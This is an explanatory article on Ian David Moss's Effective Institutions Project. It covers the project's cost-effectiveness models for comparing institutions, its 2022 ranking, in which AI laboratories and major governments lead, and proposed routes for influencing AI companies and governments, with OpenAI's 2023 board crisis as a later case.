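# Ian David Moss on which institutions shape AI outcomes and where governance effort should go

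## Ian David Moss and his method for comparing institutions

Ian David Moss is a strategist and adviser to philanthropic foundations. He leads the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), a nonprofit that studies which organisations' decisions matter most to the world and how outsiders can improve those decisions. He came to this work from the arts. In 2007, as a first-year student at the Yale School of Management, he started Createquity, a blog on arts policy and funding. He relaunched it in 2014 as a think tank that synthesised arts research, and closed it at the start of 2018. He was also research director of Fractured Atlas, an arts organisation, where, according to Grantmakers in the Arts' *Meet the bloggers*, he designed software for mapping a region's creative activity. As a consultant, he has worked with dozens of foundations and philanthropic families, and according to the Skoll Foundation's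 *Ian David Moss*, his work has guided more than $250 million in grants and spending.

EIP grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and cost-effectiveness estimates to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. In 2017 a careers-advice organisation in the movement, 80,000 Hours, published a profile by Jess Whittlestone that placed "improving institutional decision-making" among the most pressing problems. She argued that better decisions in important institutions would help with almost every other problem. Moss started a Facebook group on the subject in 2018. On 28 December 2020 Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green announced a working group, run entirely by volunteers, to coordinate the field. Clayton managed data science at a British research centre for children's social care, and Green had co-founded the French branch of the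 movement. The group planned first to develop a way of ranking the world's most important institutions, and then to review what improves decisions in practice.

By August 2021 the group had renamed itself the Effective Institutions Project. It later became an advisory and research organisation for donors and put most of its resources into AI governance, according to Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*.

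In a comment under the announcement, Moss drew on his own career to explain why he focused on decisions rather than institutions in general. Over two decades he had seen the inside of dozens of mission-driven organisations, and had found job titles, training and career tracks for strategy, operations, evaluation and leadership, but hardly any for making decisions. By contrast, a commenter who had worked in government reported that tools and analysts were plentiful there, but that leaders then decided in favour of themselves, a friend or a party donor. Both accounts can be true of different places, which would need different remedies.

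### Institutions and better decisions

In August 2021 Effective Institutions Project (EIP) published *Which Institutions? (A Framework)*, which sets out the method behind its later ranking. Moss posted it on the group's behalf and gave his personal views in the comments. EIP defines an institution as a formally organised group of people, usually bounded by a legal entity or a connected set of them. This includes companies, agencies, legislatures and foundations, but not "the media" or "the public". The 2020 announcement used a narrower definition, describing key institutions as centrally managed bodies and leaving open whether parliaments counted.

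A drawback of the broad definition is that it groups very different institutions together. One reader of the 2022 study by Effective Institutions Project, which applied the method to 41 institutions, asked how a category that includes both Amazon and the US Congress could be useful. Moss replied that even a list of only technology companies would mix vastly different sizes and capabilities, and he saw these differences as a reason to use a common yardstick. He agreed with the reader that each institution would need its own remedy.

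EIP described two ways for an institution's decisions to do more good. The institution can widen its goals to serve everyone its actions affect, not only the closest or most powerful stakeholders, or it can get better at reaching the goals it already has. EIP judged the quality of decisions by the process used to make them, because luck affects results too much. In a good process, the institution focuses on the decisions with the most at stake, considers a wide enough range of options, forecasts their consequences accurately, and acts in line with its stated goals.

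The main objection to improving institutional decision-making is that it also helps institutions with bad aims. Lizka V (2021) stated this objection most clearly in *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"*, written during an internship at the research group Rethink Priorities. The piece distinguishes value-neutral work, which develops or spreads decision tools without regard to who will use them, from value-oriented work, which either tries to improve an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good. It treats the benefit from an institution as roughly the product of how well its aims fit the general good, how well it makes decisions, and other factors such as its power. If the first factor is negative, as it might be for a company whose only aim is to open giant factory farms, better decisions make matters worse.

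One reply is that most institutions may have fairly benign aims, so spreading better tools would help on balance. Lizka V found this plausible but wanted an analysis of whether a few very harmful institutions outweigh the rest. Moss agreed that value-oriented work was more promising, but he thought the case for general tools had not been fairly considered. He argued that professional networks are so closed that well-intentioned groups may well adopt a freely available tool first. He also pointed out that decision quality is only a small part of what an institution can do. Denmark's government, for example, might make better decisions on average than the US government, but its decisions would still matter less.

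EIP anticipated this danger and built in some protection. Its framework limits purely technical help to institutions whose success would not harm the wider world. Where people are deeply cynical about an institution's official mission, EIP advised inferring its real goals from its behaviour. Anyone evaluating a particular plan also has to estimate the chance that it succeeds but leaves the world worse off, because the institution now serves its own constituents better at everyone else's expense. As a simpler rule of thumb, Moss wrote in a comment on the 2022 study that it may be unwise to give an institution better forecasting if you are not confident that its priorities are sound.

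The weak point is that only one of the framework's two models includes that estimate of harm, and EIP used the other model for its ranking.

### Two models for two kinds of choice

The specific-strategy model is for someone considering one concrete plan for one institution, such as a funder reviewing a grant application. Its three terms are opportunity, risk and cost. To estimate opportunity, the user considers how much good the change would do if it succeeded and how long the effects would last, then how much their own involvement would add to the chance of success. This last step keeps a funder from taking credit for a reform that would have happened anyway. Risk covers the harm an attempt could do beyond simply failing. A clumsy attempt may crowd out a better one over the next five years or damage relations with other institutions. Cost covers only the resources the user would add, including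 staff time.

EIP's example was a ballot initiative in Zürich that the Effective Altruism Foundation launched in 2016 to enlarge the city's development aid budget and tie it to evidence of effectiveness. A modified version passed in November 2019 with 70% of the vote and roughly doubled the budget, to about $8 million a year. EIP estimated that the campaign yielded 40 to 10,000 years of wellbeing (a unit explained below) per $100,000 spent, with a median of 1,600. The median was 400 for cash transfers to poor people and 4,000 for anti-malaria programmes.

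The generic-strategy model doesn't require a plan, and EIP meant it for comparing many institutions, most of which the user knows only in outline, or for weighing career directions. It gives a rough upper limit on what anyone could gain by engaging with an institution. EIP expected any real plan to look less promising once someone estimated its costs. EIP intended users to find institutions with large potential using the generic model, then test actual plans for them with the specific-strategy model. The generic model leaves out accidental harm because that depends on who intervenes and how.

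Both models need a unit of good, and effective altruists disagree about what it should be. Neartermists judge actions mainly by their effects on people in the coming years, while longtermists look mainly to the very long future, because far more people may live then than are alive today. EIP gave each side its own measure instead of trying to settle the dispute. The neartermist measure is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which counts changes in both the length and the quality of lives. The longtermist measure is existential risk, the risk of an event, such as extinction, that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future potential.

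A commenter objected that existential risk matters only because of the wellbeing it threatens, so WELLBYs could in principle measure both. EIP had considered this but decided against it. Adding up WELLBYs over all future people tends to favour a huge population with mediocre lives over a smaller one with great lives, and EIP did not want to build such a contested view into its calculations.

### The arithmetic

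EIP set out the generic model as a list of questions. For existential risk they run like this. Take each catastrophe in which the institution could play a part, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. How likely is it over the next century, and how much of that likelihood could the institution influence? Multiply the two, do the same for the other catastrophes, and add an allowance for dangers nobody has identified yet. The total is the existential risk attributable to the institution; call it *A*. Next, what share of *A* could a deliberate effort to improve the institution's decisions remove (*d*)? And what share of that gain would other reformers bring about anyway (*c*)? In algebra:

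Upside = *A* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

The three factors correspond to a checklist effective altruists use to choose causes. *A* is the institution's importance. The share *d* is its tractability, or how far a well-designed effort could change its decisions. The last factor is neglectedness, or how little of the change would happen without that effort.

EIP tried this on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Existing estimates of the existential risk from pandemics over the next hundred years ranged from 0.0002% to 3%, and EIP supposed that the FDA could influence between 0.1% and 5% of that risk. The FDA's maximum influence through pandemics was therefore 5% of 3%, or 0.15 percentage points. A collapse of the food system added at most 0.005 points and all other dangers at most 0.016, for a total of 0.171. EIP then guessed that better decisions could remove 60% of the FDA's contribution, and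 that half of this gain would come anyway. The upper limit on the remaining gain is therefore 0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.05 percentage points.

The lower end of the range for *A*, however, was 0.00001 points, about 17,000 times smaller than the upper end. EIP's middle guesses are also not quite consistent. It thought an attributable risk of 1 in 10,000 more plausible than the maximum, which would give an upside of 0.003 points, but its stated "more likely" range stops at 0.001.

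EIP argued that numbers like these are useful because the realistic alternative is an even vaguer impression of how important the FDA is, and because the model only has to pick up large differences between institutions. For serious work it recommended Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every input at random from its range thousands of times and shows the spread of the results. Moss, who described himself as unusually comfortable with uncertain estimates, said the numbers had taken him far less time than the reading about what the FDA might do in a catastrophe. That sounds right, and it shows that the quality of the answer comes from the reading.

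The version for WELLBYs covers ten years instead of a hundred. The user estimates, to the nearest power of ten, how much wellbeing is at stake in the institution's decisions in a typical year (*T*) and in an extreme one (*E*), such as a year of nuclear conflict for the US military. "At stake" means the gap between the institution's plausible best and worst performance. If *n* is the number of extreme years to expect in the decade, then:

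Stakes = (10 − *n*) × *T* + *n* × *E*

The user next places the institution on a scale from 0, its worst possible performance, to 100, its best. One score (*b*) is for the performance to expect if nobody intervenes. The other (*g*) assumes a massive and well-designed but still realistic ten-year effort to improve its decisions. The upside is then:

Upside = Stakes × (*g* − *b*) / 100 × (1 − *c*)

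As an invented example, suppose a typical year puts 1 million WELLBYs at stake and an extreme year 100 million, with a 1-in-100 chance of an extreme year each year, so that *n* is 0.1. Over the decade, typical years contribute 9.9 million and extreme years 10 million, so about half of the total comes from an event that will probably not happen in that time. If an intervention then raises performance from 50 to 60, and half of that gain would have happened anyway, the upside is about 1 million WELLBYs. The neartermist measure can therefore give substantial weight to rare disasters, and an institution with a central role in them can score highly on it.

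### The Executive Office of the President

The best worked example for a powerful institution comes from a reader's comment on the 2022 study, in which the Executive Office of the US President ranked near the top. According to the figures the commenter set out from EIP's spreadsheet, better decisions would cut the existential risk from the office by 50%, but 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway, and total existential risk would fall by 0.135 percentage points. The commenter did not give the risk attributable to the office, but it follows from the formula that it is 0.135 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 percentage points.

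Halving one input at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Input changed | Fall in existential risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.135 |
| Attributable risk 0.225 points, not 0.45 | 0.0675 |
| Improvement 25%, not 50% | 0.0675 |
| Share that would happen anyway 20%, not 40% | 0.18 |

The answer changes in proportion to the attributable risk and to the achievable improvement. A sceptic who thinks outsiders could achieve a tenth as much in the White House as EIP supposed should therefore cut the answer to a tenth. The share that would happen anyway affects the answer less at these values, and halving it raises the answer by only a third.

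Cost mattered more than any of these. The formula has no term for it, and the commenter assumed the effort would cost $100 million a year for a century, or $10 billion in all. That works out to 1.35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per billion dollars. Moss answered that the estimate assumed a single commitment of $100 million to one institution, perhaps spread over several years. At that cost, the same 0.135 percentage points come to 135 basis points per billion, a hundred times the commenter's figure. The commenter called this "quite optimistic", which seems fair, since it means that a sum many large foundations could afford would remove nearly a third of the existential risk attributable to the US presidency's own staff.

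Moss wrote that the absolute figures needed a "super-extra-giant grain of salt" because the model's main purpose was to compare institutions with one another. A comparison can be right despite large errors if the errors are the same for every institution. The order would stay the same if EIP overrated the power of $100 million by a factor of ten for every institution, but it could change if EIP overrated that power more for the White House than for a company of 250 people.

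## The 2022 ranking of institutions and why AI organisations lead it

In its 2022 study, the Effective Institutions Project compared 41 institutions, including OpenAI, a company of 250 people. Moss directed the project and was lead author of the report, which is dated 21 March 2022 in the list of his forum posts. The team wanted to know which institutions offered the best opportunities to improve the world, whether a few institutions held most of those opportunities, and whether neartermists and longtermists would choose different ones. The study took 250 to 300 hours, and Moss later said the team had done it on what was essentially a $25,000 grant.

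### From 1,207 names to 41

Millions of organisations fit EIP's definition of an institution, so the team had to narrow them down before scoring any. It began by merging existing lists of notable employers, large private foundations, top universities, the Fortune 100 and the companies that spend most on research. It then added government agencies and political parties, making sure to cover the most populous countries, the richest ones and the nuclear powers. This produced a long list of 1,207 institutions.

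The team then used an inventory of 55 global commissions that met between 2016 and 2021, on subjects from land use to media freedom, and counted which institutions their members came from. The United Nations, the World Bank, Oxfam International, the African Union, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum appeared most often.

Finally, EIP surveyed experts. It asked 92 of them, including retired diplomats, foundation executives and journalists, to name at least five institutions "among the most powerful or influential in the world". Thirty replied. The US presidency or executive branch, the US Congress, the Chinese party or government, and Meta each appeared in more than a third of the replies. When a reader asked why the survey had not included more longtermists, Moss answered that about a third of the respondents had some connection to effective altruism or longtermism, and that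 he had invited senior and retired people from elsewhere to balance them. He had expected the two groups to disagree more than they did.

An institution made the short list if at least two experts nominated it or if it had links to at least four of the commissions. The team added a few others on its own judgement, for a total of 77. Volunteers then wrote three-to-five-page profiles of 41 of these, covering every institution in the top priority tier and 77% of the second tier. Volunteers with no special knowledge wrote 24 of the profiles from desk research. The other 17 had a knowledgeable author, an outside reviewer or both. None of the 41 earned EIP's "robust" grade, which was for profiles that several outside experts had reviewed.

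After profiling the institutions, the team used the generic-strategy model to score each one, imagining a well-researched $100 million effort to improve it. The model had more than 1,700 variables, about 40 per institution, and a few pages of desk research is limited evidence for estimating that many.

### The top institutions and their scores

EIP ranked the institutions once by wellbeing over the next ten years and once by existential risk over the next hundred. Seven made the top ten both times.

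| Top ten for | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Both measures | Amazon, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council |
| Wellbeing only | Google, the State Council of China, the World Health Organization |
| Existential risk only | Alphabet, the European Union, the US Congress |

DeepMind and OpenAI scored high because EIP regarded them as the only two major laboratories explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do intellectual work at least as well as people in many fields. EIP thought such a system would be the most powerful technology ever created and could easily escape human control if designed badly. Both laboratories also made the ten-year list because EIP expected their products to have large effects by about 2030. OpenAI also scored well on tractability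 because EIP thought the laboratory's small size and altruistic origins would make it more open to criticism than older institutions.

The big technology companies owed their wellbeing scores as much to existing products as to AI. An ill-timed failure of Amazon's cloud computing could interrupt essential services. Few reformers were active around the company. Meta had 3.5 billion users, and its choices about what to promote or remove could affect politics in many countries. Google handled over 91% of online searches. It was not on the existential-risk list because its own AI division, Google Brain, was not aiming at general intelligence as directly as its rivals. Alphabet, which owned both Google and DeepMind, made that list because its formal power over DeepMind could become decisive as AI gained geopolitical importance.

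EIP saw the Executive Office of the US President as both powerful and unusually flexible, since every new president brings new advisers and priorities. The National Security Council, technically part of that office, had a staff in the low hundreds and had led the US response to Ebola, and EIP could easily imagine it taking on AI risk. EIP included Congress because it controls budgets and law. Congress was also prone to deadlock, but EIP hoped that existential risks were less partisan than most subjects.

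The Politburo had near-total control over policy for 1.4 billion people. The State Council, China's cabinet, ran economic policy and was the country's chief AI regulator. It was not on the longer-term list because in a crisis it would probably just carry out the Politburo's orders. The European Union had no leading AI laboratory and was not a major military power, but its rules often spread beyond its borders, and it was drafting what EIP called the first government policy to address general-purpose AI. The World Health Organization (WHO) worked directly with health officials in more than 150 countries. It was not on the existential-risk list because the estimates EIP used put the risk from pandemics well below that from other dangers.

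### The size and price of the opportunity

EIP put total existential risk at about 8% over the next century, a rough middle value from a database of published estimates that the researcher Michael Aird had assembled. It calculated that well-funded efforts at all 41 institutions could remove up to 1.2 percentage points of this risk, or 15% of the total, and that the top ten accounted for over 70% of that reduction. An average institution in the top ten therefore offered about seven times as much risk reduction as an average institution below it.

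The top ten for wellbeing also held about 70% of the total on that measure. EIP put their potential at up to 7 billion WELLBYs over ten years in the median scenario, which it equated with saving about 30 million lives. Its lower bound was about 900 million WELLBYs. EIP concluded from these figures that such work could be 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the top charities of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar.

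The arithmetic is easy to check. At $100 million each, ten institutions cost $1 billion:

- Lower bound: $1 billion ÷ 900 million = about $1.11 per WELLBY
- Median: $1 billion ÷ 7 billion = about $0.14 per WELLBY

In its 2021 framework, the Effective Institutions Project estimated that anti-malaria programmes produce a WELLBY for about $25. Dividing $25 by each of the two prices gives ratios of about 22 and 175, so the claim follows from the inputs.

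But the $25 is an estimate of what donations achieve in practice, whereas the generic-strategy model gives only a maximum. Even its "lower bound" is a cautious estimate of that maximum, so the comparison depends heavily on how much of it a real campaign would achieve. At the lower bound, a campaign that achieved less than about 4% of the maximum would do worse than anti-malaria work. At the median, the threshold is about 0.6%.

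EIP had assessed one real campaign, the Zürich aid initiative, and its median estimate there was about $62 per WELLBY, some 56 times the lower-bound cost for the top ten. A gap is expected, because Zürich's aid budget is tiny compared with what the White House or Amazon controls. But the claim depends on that greater power producing results at a similar rate, and EIP had no completed campaign at a top institution to show that it does.

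The existential-risk figures also look optimistic. The reader who worked through the Executive Office estimate noted that other published estimates are around one basis point of risk removed per billion dollars. On Moss's assumption about cost, the whole programme would remove about 100 basis points per billion. He hoped that a second edition would be less speculative.

The Effective Institutions Project prioritised the relative rankings over the absolute numbers, and judged the rankings by whether they "made sense and were defensible". That was a reasonable use of limited time, but it weakens the model as a check on the team's judgement, because the team had a reason to revisit the inputs whenever a ranking looked wrong. Moss admitted that he had once considered dropping the model and publishing only the survey. He kept it because he had learned which conclusions were robust by changing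 the numbers. At first he shared the spreadsheet only on request, worried that people would pass it around without the caveats, but he made it public when several readers asked.

### Candidates chosen for their power

The claim that a few institutions hold most of the opportunity drew the most searching criticism. One reader pointed out that the survey had asked about power, and the model had then scored only institutions already thought powerful. A less prominent institution might offer more for the same money. For example, the reader suggested that spending $100 million to get university careers services around the world to give advice focused on doing good might achieve more than spending it on the US president's office. It may also be best to start with less powerful institutions. Campaigners against battery cages for hens, for instance, worked on companies before they turned to policymakers.

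Moss replied that a trial at a smaller institution could be part of a long-term plan for a larger one and be funded from the same $100 million. He conceded that a reform aimed at no institution in particular, such as the careers services, might still do more good per dollar, even if opportunities cluster when institutions are compared one by one. He described his confidence in the finding as "moderately low" and called it a working hypothesis, though he would be surprised if the top ten's share fell below 55% once EIP had scored all 77 institutions on the short list.

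That prediction doesn't really answer the reader, because EIP had chosen the other 36 institutions in the same way as the first 41. As a better test, the reader suggested scoring a few bodies that nobody would call powerful, such as the unit that supports the treaty banning biological weapons. Some concentration is also likely in any list scored by this method, because multiplying several factors that each vary widely tends to produce a few very large results and many small ones.

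EIP also argued for starting with powerful institutions because its model's results overlapped with expert opinion. Eight of the 13 institutions in its two top-ten lists were among those the experts named most often, even though the experts had considered only power and the model also included tractability and neglectedness. But EIP had used expert nominations to help choose which institutions to score, so part of the overlap came from the procedure.

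Another reader, who worked in AI governance, suspected that tractability had hardly affected the result, since Meta ranked near the top even though its staff had protested publicly with little effect. Moss replied that the model did assume larger, more bureaucratic and more socially distant organisations were harder to change, unless evidence suggested otherwise. He also thought the reader might be too pessimistic about access, and mentioned that he shared seven LinkedIn connections with the White House chief of staff, though this is weak evidence of influence. He added that judging tractability usually takes inside knowledge, which the team lacked for most of the institutions, and that one purpose of the ranking was to decide where to seek it.

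Even if such different bodies can be compared by a common yardstick, as Moss argues, the ranking still depends on where EIP drew the lines between them. Counting the National Security Council with the Executive Office, the State Council with the Politburo, and DeepMind and Google with Alphabet would reduce the 13 names to nine. To avoid counting the same influence twice, EIP credited a parent body only with its direct power over a subdivision, such as the power to choose its head. Even so, an organisation that EIP divided into parts could take several places in a top ten, while an equally important one that it left whole could take only one.

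Whole classes of institution are missing from both lists. A chemical engineer who read the study had expected to see oil companies, drug makers, consumer-goods firms, arms manufacturers and scientific bodies. Drug makers, for instance, decide whether poor countries can have cheap copies of their medicines. Given its sources, the long list probably included such firms, but to advance past it they needed expert nominations, seats on commissions or the team's favour. EIP had already said in the study that it planned to profile more institutions, partly to avoid settling on too narrow a set of options.

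### The influence of the AI risk estimates

On the longtermist side, AI organisations lead the ranking largely because the estimates of AI risk in Aird's database were generally much higher than those for other dangers. The model multiplies an institution's influence over a danger by the size of that danger, so moderate influence over a large AI risk outweighs dominant influence over a small pandemic risk. EIP acknowledged this and warned that its results would be inaccurate if the database had drawn too heavily on people unusually pessimistic about AI.

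The ten-year ranking offers only partly independent support. It measures wellbeing and has most of the same institutions at the top, but the wellbeing calculation included extreme scenarios, which for some institutions were existential or near-existential catastrophes. EIP also gave institutions credit each year for preparing for such events.

EIP's lower-bound estimates provide better support, since they still put the US presidency, Google, Meta and the Politburo near the top. All four have enormous influence over ordinary life, whatever happens with AI. Moss drew much the same conclusion when the reader from AI governance asked why the list leaned so heavily towards AI. He said that, apart from OpenAI and DeepMind, the list mostly showed that institutions that are "powerful anyway" will also matter for AI. A reader who doubts the AI risk estimates therefore has most reason to doubt the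 rankings of OpenAI and DeepMind, and less reason to doubt that of the White House. If the ranking had counted only everyday effects and no extreme scenarios, the African Union would also have scored high, because it covers 1.3 billion people and its members are still building it.

### The list in 2026

EIP kept Google off the existential-risk list because Google Brain was not pursuing general intelligence directly enough, but added that this "could easily change". It changed within about a year, when Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI has grown from 250 people to several thousand, so its size no longer counts in favour of its tractability.

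Anthropic is the most conspicuous omission. The study mentions it once, in the profile of OpenAI, as the new organisation that several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had left to found. By 2026 Anthropic had joined OpenAI and Google among the leading AI developers. EIP had picked out two of these three about four years earlier, a good result for 300 hours of work. Its procedure could easily miss Anthropic, because a company founded in 2021 could hardly feature in lists of the largest employers or on commissions that had met since 2016. Only the experts or the team itself could have put it forward.

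Six of the 13 institutions on the list, all technology companies, were less than 30 years old, and EIP warned that any of them might be gone or much diminished before the end of the study's hundred-year period. A reader asked why the study had left out FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then a major donor to effective altruist causes. Moss agreed that it should have been considered, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

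Founders Pledge, which recommends EIP to donors, has since argued that better algorithms, leaked models and cheaper computing are increasing the number of institutions that could matter for AI. If so, the top ten's share of the opportunity should shrink, but confirming this would require a new round of scoring.

The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) had promised a second edition of the ranking for the winter of 2022–23, and hoped to keep the list up to date in the way GiveWell updates its top charities. As of March 2026, Moss had not posted a second edition on the forum where the first appeared. When EIP opened a grant fund in December 2022, it was still most interested in proposals that focused on the institutions it had ranked highest. *Introducing The Observatory*, which later launched EIP's newsletter, describes continuous monitoring of key institutions as the core of EIP's work and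 doesn't mention a new ranking.

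## Ways to influence AI companies, governments and regulators

In its 2022 ranking of institutions, the Effective Institutions Project recommended first learning more about the top ones, to find out what would improve them and at what cost. It did not intend the ranking as a list of places to start lobbying, but the study did sketch ways to influence most of the top institutions. It also argued that reformers needed a new method of choosing where to work.

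### Four approaches to reform

The study divides reform efforts into those that specialise in an issue and those that specialise in an audience. Issue specialists, such as those working on nuclear security, approach whichever institutions matter for their issue. They know the policy details thoroughly, but officials with broader responsibilities may see them as a narrow interest and be slow to trust them. Audience specialists advise one group, such as the policymakers of one country, on many issues. They can have great influence with that group and almost none elsewhere. Nobody coordinates who works on which audience, so some very powerful institutions get little attention.

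Other reformers promote a tool or practice that they think would improve any institution, such as forecasting, voting reform or transparency rules. EIP thought these were often good ideas. But these tools spread to the institutions that want them, which are not necessarily the ones where they would do the most good, and a complex institution may have several faults that no single tool can fix.

EIP's own alternative, which it called "system-centred", is for reformers to look for the best opportunities anywhere, without first choosing an issue, an audience or a tool. EIP believed this approach had few if any precedents, and based the case for it on two results of the ranking. First, the best opportunities seemed to lie in a few institutions that have little to do with one another, so a specialist in the US Congress, for example, would have no standing at Amazon or in Beijing. Second, neartermists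 and longtermists would choose largely the same institutions, so reformers could pick an institution before an issue. Moss added in a comment that effective altruists had neglected work tailored to particular institutions in favour of studying general remedies.

A reader familiar with performance psychology doubted that a small organisation could work this way, comparing it to someone who coaches athletes alone and has to specialise in one technique because there is no time to experiment with several. Moss answered that EIP did not expect to run programmes itself, at least at first, and would support other people's projects with money, recruits and contacts. That deals with the shortage of staff, but a group that might work anywhere still has to understand many places, which by Moss's own account takes a long time.

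### Openings and inside knowledge

Moss argued, in reply to a reader who worked in AI governance, that an institution's tractability, or capacity for change, depends on circumstances inside and outside it. Reform is often easiest when much else has to change anyway, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. He added that outsiders find it hard to recognise when change is possible. Protests by Meta's staff, for example, had achieved little visible change, but only someone who knew the company very well could tell whether protest there was hopeless or had greatly improved the chances of the next attempt.

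Moss concluded that reformers without such knowledge should mostly build capacities that are useful in many situations, because a specific plan can easily fail when circumstances change. One of these capacities was detailed knowledge of an institution. EIP's volunteers had begun to build it by asking who had ultimate and practical authority in each institution, how it changed its priorities, and whether reformers could influence a subdivision even if the leadership resisted.

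This is sensible advice, but it is hard to hold anyone to it. A funder can check whether a new committee exists, but general capacity may produce nothing visible for years. Until there is an opportunity to use that capacity, funders can't easily tell whether the preparation is useful.

### Routes into the companies

For Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, EIP suggested making sure the board was well educated about AI safety. EIP's own findings give some reason to doubt how much this would achieve. It found little evidence that the parent company made important decisions apart from mergers and acquisitions. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also still held a controlling interest, so well-informed directors could ask management better questions but could not defy the founders for long.

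EIP wanted DeepMind's safety staff to stay influential, so that concern for safety would shape product decisions and not turn into a "public relations fig leaf". Many people involved with effective altruism worked at DeepMind or with it, including Allan Dafoe, who led its long-term strategy and governance team. But Google had taken direct control of DeepMind's health division in 2018, and reports in May 2021 suggested that a Google council would take over ethical oversight of DeepMind's research from the laboratory's own ethics board.

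EIP made a very similar case for OpenAI, where reformers had already gained formal power. A nonprofit owned the company and, in EIP's word, "ostensibly" governed it. Open Philanthropy, a funder affiliated with effective altruism, had given OpenAI $30 million, and the grant led to a board seat for Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, later replaced him. Even with these directors, OpenAI had shifted its effort towards making its systems more capable and lost the safety researchers who founded Anthropic.

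EIP had no comparable plan for Meta or Amazon. It said neartermists would probably want to change Meta's content moderation and recommendation algorithms, while longtermists would be more interested in its AI researchers. It also wondered how much there was to try at Meta that others had not already tried.

### Routes into governments

The main way to influence the Executive Office of the US President was through appointments. Presidents find their senior advisers largely through personal networks, so EIP thought that a career aimed at becoming such an adviser, or at being asked to recommend one, could have a very large effect. Americans could also campaign in presidential elections. Fewer than 80,000 votes across several key states had decided each of the previous two.

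Within that office, EIP proposed a unit at the National Security Council (NSC) for existential risks from new technologies. NSC staff scan for threats and coordinate the departments, and EIP expected planning in quiet years to help in a crisis. The NSC was a reasonable choice. A former official at the White House science office told Statecraft that the science office had no formal power and was traditionally like a "little brother" to the NSC, especially on technology. According to Founders Pledge, EIP later commissioned reports on how to strengthen institutions such as the NSC.

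EIP suggested a "future generations" caucus in Congress, a group of members from both parties who would focus on catastrophic and existential risks. The caucus would be modelled on similar work in the UK Parliament, and EIP hoped it would build agreement across party lines.

EIP was interested in the European Union because of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to influence governments and companies elsewhere. The standard example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, which companies around the world adapted to. If AI rules spread in the same way, improving a draft EU law would also affect companies in California.

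EIP saw only limited opportunities to influence the Chinese government. The Politburo has few staff in some policy areas and asks for advice from academics and think tanks, most of them state-run. The State Council seeks expert advice more actively and sometimes brings universities and think tanks together in "national teams". Some of its agencies had worked with Western consultants on climate change. EIP thought AI safety, climate change and biological risks were the most promising subjects, because the Chinese government could see that its own citizens' welfare was at stake. EIP expected people and organisations within China to be much better placed than foreigners to advise the government.

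### What the critics asked

EIP called several of these ideas speculative, and readers asked how anyone would carry them out. One wanted to know how outsiders would educate Alphabet's board or influence Amazon or the president's office, and what they would want to change. Moss replied that specific interventions were largely outside the scope of a preliminary study and would come later in the year. The reader from AI governance found this reply more defensive than responsive. That reader did not think anyone could act on the list as it stood, and suspected that reformers would struggle to get into the "inner rings" where they could gain the knowledge Moss was asking for.

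EIP had counted it as an advantage that each president can easily change the White House's structure and priorities. The same reader noticed that the next president can undo those changes just as easily. EIP's calculations cover a hundred years, so a reform that lasts for one or two presidencies should count for much less than a permanent one.

Moss considered access beyond his own connections to the White House chief of staff, arguing that everyone in effective altruism and EIP's circle could together reach much further. The project team included people who worked at a big technology company, a leading consulting firm, the World Bank and the UK government.

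Contacts can get a proposal heard, but they may not get it adopted. Supporters of pandemic preparedness got $30 billion into Joe Biden's Build Back Better plan, but the money disappeared as the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, spent eight years and $100 million on a campaign that helped win a provision in the same law allowing Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices. That campaign was for one reform on one issue, whereas EIP assumed in its model that the same sum could halve the existential risk attributable to the president's office.

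### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Two later events give some idea of how such routes work in practice. EIP did not choose these events as tests or draw the conclusions given here.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of "consistent candor", in the words of Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Two of the four remaining directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Reformers had about as strong a formal position as they could hope for at a leading AI company, since the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive and was willing to use it.

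Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. By Monday he was due to join Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023). More than 90% of OpenAI's employees demanded his return and the board's resignation, and threatened to follow him to Microsoft (LegalTech News, 2024). By 22 November the parties had agreed in principle to reinstate him under a new board of three (Zvi, *OpenAI*, 2023). Adam D'Angelo was the only old director to stay, while Toner and McCauley left.

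EIP was right to distinguish ultimate from practical authority, because OpenAI's board had the former while the staff and Microsoft had the latter. Scientific American concluded that commercial interests now controlled the nonprofit entirely. That is a slight overstatement, since Altman did not return to the board at once and, as INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* pointed out, none of the remaining founders had a seat on the interim board. The directors also weakened their own position by acting without warning and explaining little. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, but the staff had sided with him long before then.

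For Alphabet, this suggests that educating directors will achieve little in a crisis unless employees and major investors would back them. More encouragingly, the episode shows that staff can overturn a board's decision within days if nearly all of them agree and have somewhere else to work. A safety team is far too small to do that alone, so it would first have to persuade its colleagues.

### The National Security Council in 2025

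In May 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the NSC and moved many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. Reports differ on the numbers. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a staff of 350 and an expected cut of about half. Slattery and Holland (2025), in *White House National Security Council slashes staff in dramatic restructuring, sources say*, reported that the NSC had more than 300 staff under Biden, well under half that number just before the cuts, and would keep about 50. Their sources also expected some sections to merge or disappear, possibly including those for African affairs and for multilateral organisations such as NATO. If those sections were vulnerable, a new unit for speculative technological risks would probably have been vulnerable too.

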